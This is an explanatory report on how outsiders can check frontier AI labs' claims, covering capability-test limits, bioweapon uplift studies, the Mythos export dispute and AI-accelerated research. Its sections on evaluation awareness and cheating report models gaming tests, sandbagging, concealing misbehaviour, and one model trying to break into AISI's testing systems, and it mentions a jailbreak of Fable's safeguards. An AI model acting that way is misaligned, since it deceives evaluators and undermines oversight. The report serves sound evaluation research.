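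The letter helped Anthropic in June, but it was awkward for the claims the company had made in April. Anthropic still said Mythos 5 was better at this work than any other model. These positions are compatible because a jailbreak may reveal only a little of what a model can do. Amazon's report could therefore show nothing special about Fable even if the underlying system was far ahead of its competitors.

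The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5. The group had more than 100 members, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

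### What does an official reaction prove?

The ban shows that senior officials were worried enough to disrupt one of the country's most valuable companies, but it doesn't independently confirm what Mythos can do. The immediate dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards worked, and the government published no test results with its order. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That view would be useful confirmation if it came from the government's own tests, but not if the official was relying on Anthropic's April announcement.

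Officials can also have other motives. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some export limits on AI may be justified, asked whether security concerns were really driving the decision. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the policy to several factors, including anxiety about China and uncertainty about what the technology can do.

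For the same reasons, lifting the ban didn't show that the model was harmless. Anthropic had changed a filter on Fable but had not announced any change to the underlying system's abilities. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. These are the risks that a product will reach the wrong users, and they depend on safeguards and access as well as on ability.

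How governments use the model may be more informative than whether they ban it. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. The NSA has its own expert hackers, so it has little reason to use a tool that doesn't work. But its results are secret, so the public can't use them to judge how well Mythos performs against defended networks, which AISI's ranges didn't include.

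## What can a capability test show, and what can it not show?

Capability tests support claims that a model is dangerous better than claims that it is safe. If a model genuinely breaks into a simulated network even once, it can do so under the conditions of the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped it too early, given it poor tools or set it up badly. Even a long series of failures shows only that the model did not succeed with the testers' methods.

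Capability tests can greatly underestimate what a model can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how Meta used its own tests to rule out dangerous hacking ability in a model. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, so Meta's conclusion may have been right, but its low scores did not support it.

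### How budget, tools and repeated tries change the score

Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens or steps, to keep costs down and make results comparable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and Irregular set these limits much higher. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after passing 10 million. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average attempt cost around $10, which many criminals could afford.

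The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability went from about two hours of expert work to about 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. No model finished "The Last Ones", the simulated attack that Mythos was the first to complete, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

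*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven benchmarks and found that more computing raised scores much more on some than on others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath. On a software engineering benchmark that testers already run with up to 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points. Testers can plot scores against the token budget to see whether they have stopped rising, but even if they have, the model might score higher with different tools.

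Feedback also affects a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they did not. Hackers often get this feedback because they can see whether an exploit works.

The number of tries allowed can change a score just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several tries allowed and got about 0.72. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. OpenAI reported a score of 99.2% for Astra on reverse-engineering problems, with four tries allowed at each. If the problems were equally hard and the tries independent, a model that succeeded on 70% of tries would get the same score.

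Whether several tries are a fair measure depends on whether the user can tell which one worked. A hacker usually can, but someone following faulty laboratory instructions might not find out for weeks.

Scores can also differ more between testers than between models. On a group of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already scored 0.51 with the older model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman objected that the company didn't explain why.

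### How much can ten attempts tell us?

AISI gave each version of Mythos ten attempts at "The Last Ones". The table shows the remaining uncertainty about each version's success rate as an exact 95% confidence interval. The interval excludes a success rate only if, at that rate, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of getting at least as many successes as AISI observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of getting at most that many.

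| Successes in ten attempts | True success rates that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 (early Mythos, and GPT-5.5) | 7% to 65% |
| 6 (newer Mythos) | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

The ranges for three and six successes overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for the difference. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. The newer version probably was better, since it also finished a range that the early one had failed, but its six successes alone are weak evidence of that.

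The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full successes, because a model that completes 31 of the 32 steps counts as a failure in the table, just like one that completes two.

A claim that a model is dangerous can hold up despite this much uncertainty. Even if the early version's true success rate were only 7%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A claim that a model is safe needs far more evidence. A model that fails ten times in a row might still have a true success rate of nearly a third, and testers would need about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to that task, with those tools and that budget.

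### From a test score to harm

A lab that warns of danger usually goes beyond its model's test results and claims that the model has a general skill, that real attackers could use the skill, and that serious harm would follow. Each claim adds uncertainty. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about 51%.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to examine these steps, based on how psychologists judge tests of people. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a score is valid evidence for a particular claim, not whether the test is good in general. Some claims are about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from an algebra textbook. Others are about a construct, an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning, which testers can measure only indirectly.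 The further a claim goes beyond what testers measured, the more evidence it needs.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by the same researchers, applies this to GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It finds that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer such questions. The score is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, and it doesn't establish a general ability to reason.

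A model that has completed "The Last Ones" may not be good at attacking networks in general. To infer general skill, testers need tasks that cover the relevant kinds of network and attack (content validity). They also need a score that reflects hacking skill and not something else, such as memory of a published solution (construct validity). Testing the model on several varied ranges would give better evidence than many attempts at one.

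How much a test of skill shows about real attacks depends on its external validity, or whether the result holds in other settings. AISI's ranges had no active defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is now too capable for such simple settings, and that realistic tests probably need people who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

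AISI has also run models on its ranges with the developers' cyber filters switched off and the internet available, so a success there may not carry over to the product that customers use.

Inferring harm from attacks requires predictive validity, which here means evidence that higher scores go with more damage in the world. That evidence has to come from records of real attacks, because no test can measure how many people want to carry out an attack or how quickly others will repair their systems.

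*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack evidence of construct validity. That goes too far for most claims about dangerous hacking capabilities, where the test is often a small version of the real task. As Salaudeen and colleagues point out, an imperfect test can still support a modest claim. The criticism is stronger for question-and-answer tests that labs use instead of watching people work.

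*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true before a model's failure on a test can support a claim that it is safe. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm and drawn out its full ability. The task must also be one that a dangerous model could not fail. For instance, a model might be unable to take over a simulated network but still cause a serious breach by writing an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password.

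Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. They think labs might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, because experts can study what attackers do. They doubt that anyone can yet justify them for AI acting on its own, which might find methods that people have not considered.

Labs also use tests of current models to judge whether the next one will be dangerous. For this to work, warning signs must appear early enough for the lab to notice them and respond. Barnett and Thiergart say no method exists for predicting how much time will pass between the warning signs and the danger. That time can be short. Mythos came out two months after Opus 4.6 and was far better at writing exploits.

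### Did the labs' tests support their safety claims?

In 2025, Stein-Perlman examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models were not too dangerous, and concluded that the evidence mostly did not support the labs' claims. The models often scored high, and the labs rarely explained why the scores were not high enough to worry about.

OpenAI's o3 model did well on one biological test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain how it had decided they hadn't reached that point. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores with people's. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 had done "generally" better than an earlier model on three cyber ranges, two of which the earlier model had already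 passed, but didn't give Opus 4's scores.

Anthropic had also said that one of its biological tests had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. In its next report, it said the new models scored below the threshold on that test but did not mention the problem.

One reader replied that the labs' high thresholds might be reasonable because tests did not require the long-term memory and continued learning that real work does, so a model could beat experts on a test and still be much less useful than they are. This is a fair point about what the scores mean, but the labs had not made it themselves. Stein-Perlman asked them to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, and explaining this would take them little effort.

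Since then, labs have more often conceded that their models may be dangerous. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote in a follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, that the labs' case for safety now depended on their safeguards. OpenAI treats Astra as able to help novices with biological threats and rates its cyber ability Critical, so it needs to show that its safeguards work rather than that those abilities are absent.

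One successful jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard has a weakness, but it is hard to prove that a safeguard has none, because a search can miss them. Long testing of Fable found no universal jailbreak, but Amazon's researchers soon got past some of its safeguards.

The labs' explanations have improved in places. OpenAI published the cutoff it used for Astra on a protein-prediction task. Some organisations now state their token limits, though AISI found in March 2026 that this practice was still inconsistent.

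Labs also rely on alignment assessments, which test how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A 2026 post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argued that these assessments are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them seem. One reason is that the models probably recognise many of the tests.

### Saturated tests and evaluation awareness

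A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right. It can still show that they have an ability, but not how far the ability extends beyond the test or which of the best models is ahead. For example, when the AI Security Institute removes the 2.5 million token limit from its shorter cyber tasks, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate how long a task they could handle. It keeps the limit partly so that it can still compare models, and says that doing so understates what they can do.

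Recognising a test does not make a model better at breaking into networks, so evaluation awareness mainly affects tests of behaviour. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. These counts miss any awareness a model does not put into words. Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

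Experiments suggest that awareness of being tested changes how models behave. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher described an experiment in which a team edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when the team removed its remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks. The edits did not account for all of the model's behaviour, and the team did not fully know why. Still, the results are a reason to suspect that a model will behave somewhat worse in real use than in a test it recognises.

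A model might also underperform on purpose, which IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* calls sandbagging, and so appear less capable than it is.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with awareness that does not appear in the written reasoning. It warns that without this access, governments and other outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims that a model won't escape human control.

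Even a clean result can be hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that this was easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Cheating

Cheating undermines passing results, the stronger kind of evidence, because a model that found the answer key has not shown the skill being tested. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on AISI's cyber tests without being told to. It counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. The models were supposed to hack a particular target, but some searched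 the internet for solutions, attacked other systems or probed the testing software for the answer.

AISI used another AI model as a monitor to search the records of each attempt for cheating, and checked the monitor against cases that people had identified. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports 475 attempts per model. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. Differences of two or three points between models could also be due to chance.

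In one case, AISI had mistakenly made a task impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Asking the models about their cheating afterwards did not work well. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often called it allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

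A model's attempt to cheat does not make its score wrong if someone catches it. AISI says its staff read the records behind every capability result it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results. This is a good safeguard, but reviewers could still fail to recognise a cheat. The American government's testers at CAISI have also found cheating in their own tests, and NIST describes a tool they built to search old test records for it.

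Marking every cheat as a failure can also understate what a model can do. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web research test, and decrypted the answers. In one version of the test, Anthropic later found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

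The treatment of cheating mattered much more in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
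| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it and on the long-term trend.

The next table assumes that testers have checked for cheating and leaked answers.

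| Claim | What a capability test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | It did the task under the stated conditions | How often it would succeed elsewhere |
| It is better than an earlier model | It scored higher with the same tools and budget | Whether the lead would change with a larger budget |
| It cannot do the task | It failed with this much effort | Whether better elicitation would change the result |
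| It helps novices cause harm | It has knowledge that could help them | How much better people do with it than without it |
| It behaves safely | It behaved well in the situations tested | What it does when it sees no sign of a test |
| Its safeguards work | They resisted the attacks that testers tried | Whether someone will find another way through |
| It speeds up the lab's research | It can complete particular research tasks | How much faster the whole lab works |
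| It will cause serious harm | It has some of the abilities that the harm would require | What attackers and defenders will do |

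## Can outsiders verify that AI helps people make biological weapons?

Outsiders can check only indirectly whether AI helps people make biological weapons. AISI can build a simulated network and see whether a model can attack it, but nobody can ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them. Testers instead question the model, have experts judge written plans, or have people practise related skills on harmless materials. The most useful studies compare people who have a model with people who don't. Each test leaves out part of what an attacker would have to do, so an outsider can confirm a result and still not know how dangerous the model is.

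### "Cannot rule out" and "can"

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards in May 2025 without claiming that the model could help someone make a weapon. *Activating ASL-3 protections* said the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that the company can't show to be far enough below the danger threshold. Anthropic later explained that, as test scores rose, it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people who have basic scientific training make a weapon.

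OpenAI took a similar step two months later. In June, it had predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that coming models would reach "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software for its user, as having reached that level. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help.

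Saying that a model might help people make biological weapons is a much weaker claim than saying that it can. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could seriously help a novice. The lab is right to say it can't rule this out, and probably right to add safeguards. But if it gave five models the same 20% estimate, and the estimates were accurate, on average one of the five would be dangerous.

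Precautionary classifications are also hard to prove wrong. A later study that finds little uplift doesn't show that the lab was wrong to be unsure. A critic would have to show that the evidence at the time ruled out the danger, and the lab holds most of that evidence.

The distinction soon disappeared from public debate. *Fortune* reported OpenAI's decision under the headline *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025). But the article quoted two OpenAI employees who said they did not know whether the model could do this. One of them, Boaz Barak, also called the risk "very real", which is consistent with being unsure but easy to misread as certainty.

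In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. According to the Washington Examiner, the report described scientists who had used the models to develop such weapons.

Anthropic has also described this risk more firmly in a summary than in the full text. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says in the summary that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The body says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes that threshold, and that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did.

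Still, the labs' claims have become stronger since 2025. OpenAI now treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that its tests showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere.

Anthropic also makes a safety claim about the same models, that they fall short of a higher threshold for helping to develop new kinds of weapon. In June, it said this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. A model could easily meet the old wording and fall short of the new one.

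### What the question sets measure

The best-known test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It asks about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026, compared with the experts' average of 22%.

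The experts scored low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking out all the true ones. If every question had five statements and each judgement were independent, a virologist who judged 74% of the statements correctly would score 22%, and a model that judged 90% correctly would score 59%. The model would still be clearly better, but its lead in judging statements would be 16 percentage points, not the 37-point gap between the scores.

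Small differences between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Developers also use different parts of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out all questions with images. It also warns that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

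The company Scale AI developed a newer question set for chemistry, DualChem, with CAISSI, the American government's testing centre. Its 600 questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale keeps them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best got about 67% right. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous. Like the VCT, though, DualChem tests models alone, not people using them.

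### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest published trial of uplift in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks without guidance. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for skills needed to build a virus.

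The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. One was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under stronger safeguards a month earlier. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
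| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result, in the first row, shows no benefit from AI, but it is very imprecise because only nine people completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI users succeeding about a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

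Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. AI users successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

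The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results were known, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it. After the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

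The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading labs, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The published result supports the labs' warnings less than most experts expected, so the trial does not look like an attempt to make the models seem dangerous.

### Uplift on a screen

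Novices gained much more in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. About 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

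The study, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were supposed to have AI, which may have affected their effort. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, although each worked both with and without AI. A few found some of the questions online. But the effect is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

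AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, found a similar effect for planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a sensitive laboratory procedure as those with only the internet. AISI tested this in a real laboratory, which is better evidence than having experts grade the plans on paper.

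AISI, a government body, also says its internal studies show that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This supports part of the labs' claim, but success with AI shows uplift only if novices do worse without it. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells.

### Why can a model score so well and help so little?

A user may be unable to get or use an answer that a model can give. Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT in precise technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In their trial, models often gave wrong answers on one task that required detailed design work. Participants who had AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often.

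Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence of this problem. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the results worse. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

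AI could also greatly improve novices' scores on a test of knowledge but barely change their success rate in a trial, if most of them fail for lack of manual skill. Suppose that 80% of novices can find good instructions online and that AI raises this to 95%, but only 8% of those with good instructions have the manual skill to finish. The success rate would rise from 6.4% to 7.6%. In a trial the size of Active Site's, about five people would succeed without AI and six with it.

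### Skill, materials and public information

Sceptics argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, and that few people have failed because of it. Much of the relevant information is already public. Making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and tacit skill, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down. On this view, a model that answers hard questions mainly makes information easier to find.

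Active Site's trial supports part of this argument. Most participants failed the core tasks even though they had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would first have to obtain the laboratory and materials, and then put all the steps together, which the trial did not require.

But the trial also gives a reason to doubt the importance of tacit skill. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult for people without a teacher, but most novices managed it with or without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, cites an analysis arguing that people overstate such barriers in general.

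Barak answered the point about public information when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. He said that in 2024 models may have only repeated what a search could find, but that this was no longer true. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by AISI support him, since both compared AI with an internet search and found a large difference. He also argued that materials are less of a barrier to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so security depends more on how scarce the knowledge and skills are. OpenAI had written a month earlier that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

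Sceptics can also point out that few people seem to want to make biological weapons. The Next Web reports that for 11 months, about 50,000 contractors working on Anthropic's models could use them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. They had around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used another model to search these for harmful biology, and staff read the most suspicious ones that had no innocent explanation and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is mildly reassuring, but contractors doing paid work are not a good sample of would-be attackers, and only Anthropic has searched the records.

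### Newer models and more skilled users

AI labs release models faster than laboratory trials can test them. They launched four frontier models during Active Site's trial, and its results came out six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a METR article whose author helped to run it. The article suggests running such trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between. The trial is good evidence about Opus 4, but Astra and Mythos 5.1 are more than a year newer, and their makers' claims are stronger.

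The forecasters who saw the 2025 results expected gradual change. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI improves, but in this case they had overestimated how much it would help people.

An average can also hide large benefits to a few people. If AI turned one novice in 1,000 into a capable attacker, a group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one such person, while a lab with hundreds of millions of users would have many.

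*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will make experts dangerous first. The biosecurity review suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Active Site's trial found no sign that those with more biology experience benefited more, but all the participants were close to beginners and the team could check this on only one task.

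This is a good reason to worry about skilled users, but it doesn't support every claim the labs have made. OpenAI's "High" level is about novices, and Anthropic's lower threshold is about people with basic technical backgrounds. The participants in Active Site's trial were quite close to those groups. Someone who responds to the trial by arguing that AI could help experts is defending a different claim, which has weaker evidence.

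Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, the company asked specialists to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it was about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. Anthropic said it placed the model below the threshold for new weapons partly because the model's original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and it made mistakes that take a lot of expertise to catch.

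In a separate exercise, biologists used the model to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but this is their opinion. The exercise could not measure uplift because every team had the model.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside reading of the published evidence, agrees that the model probably falls below the threshold. But it notes that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, and that the company disclosed no outside check of this judgement before release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers trials that measure how much AI helps experts the most relevant evidence about biological risk. It says that only Anthropic runs these trials,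 that they follow no common standard, and that nobody else can replicate them.

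## Can outsiders check claims whose evidence the lab keeps private?

When a lab keeps the evidence for a claim private, the public has to rely on someone else who has seen it, such as an evaluator the lab has given access, a victim with its own records, or a government agency. How far the public can trust their account depends on what they saw, who chose it and how much of it they can publish. The table compares four such claims from November 2025 to December 2026.

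| Claim | Who held the evidence | Who else saw some of it | What could expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic | METR, over 11 weeks | Another reviewer with similar access |
| Spies used Claude to run most of a hacking campaign | Anthropic, and the targets for their own systems | The authorities Anthropic worked with | A target's own account |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research, over six days | Hugging Face's records |
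| AI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography | OpenAI and Anthropic | The US government | Publication, or rediscovery by someone else |

### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic?

Anthropic published some of its own figures in September 2026. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development on models, up from none in February. By "leading", Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise it. The figure doesn't measure how fast the work goes.

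METR tried to measure the speed itself, working from 12 August to 29 October and publishing its assessment on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. Two Anthropic researchers helped to collect and analyse the data, so METR was partly checking figures that the company's own staff had prepared.

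METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and METR was less sure about messier work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into a single number. METR found that Anthropic's models climbed this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Across all developers, the figure was about 1.4 times. Some of the difference may be because METR had scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

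Anthropic finished training three of those unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. thezvi points out that people who saw only the public models could still argue that Anthropic had made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that much harder to argue, and testing the public products would not have revealed those scores.

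The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considered that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. But METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company that did not use AI, and it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

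Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

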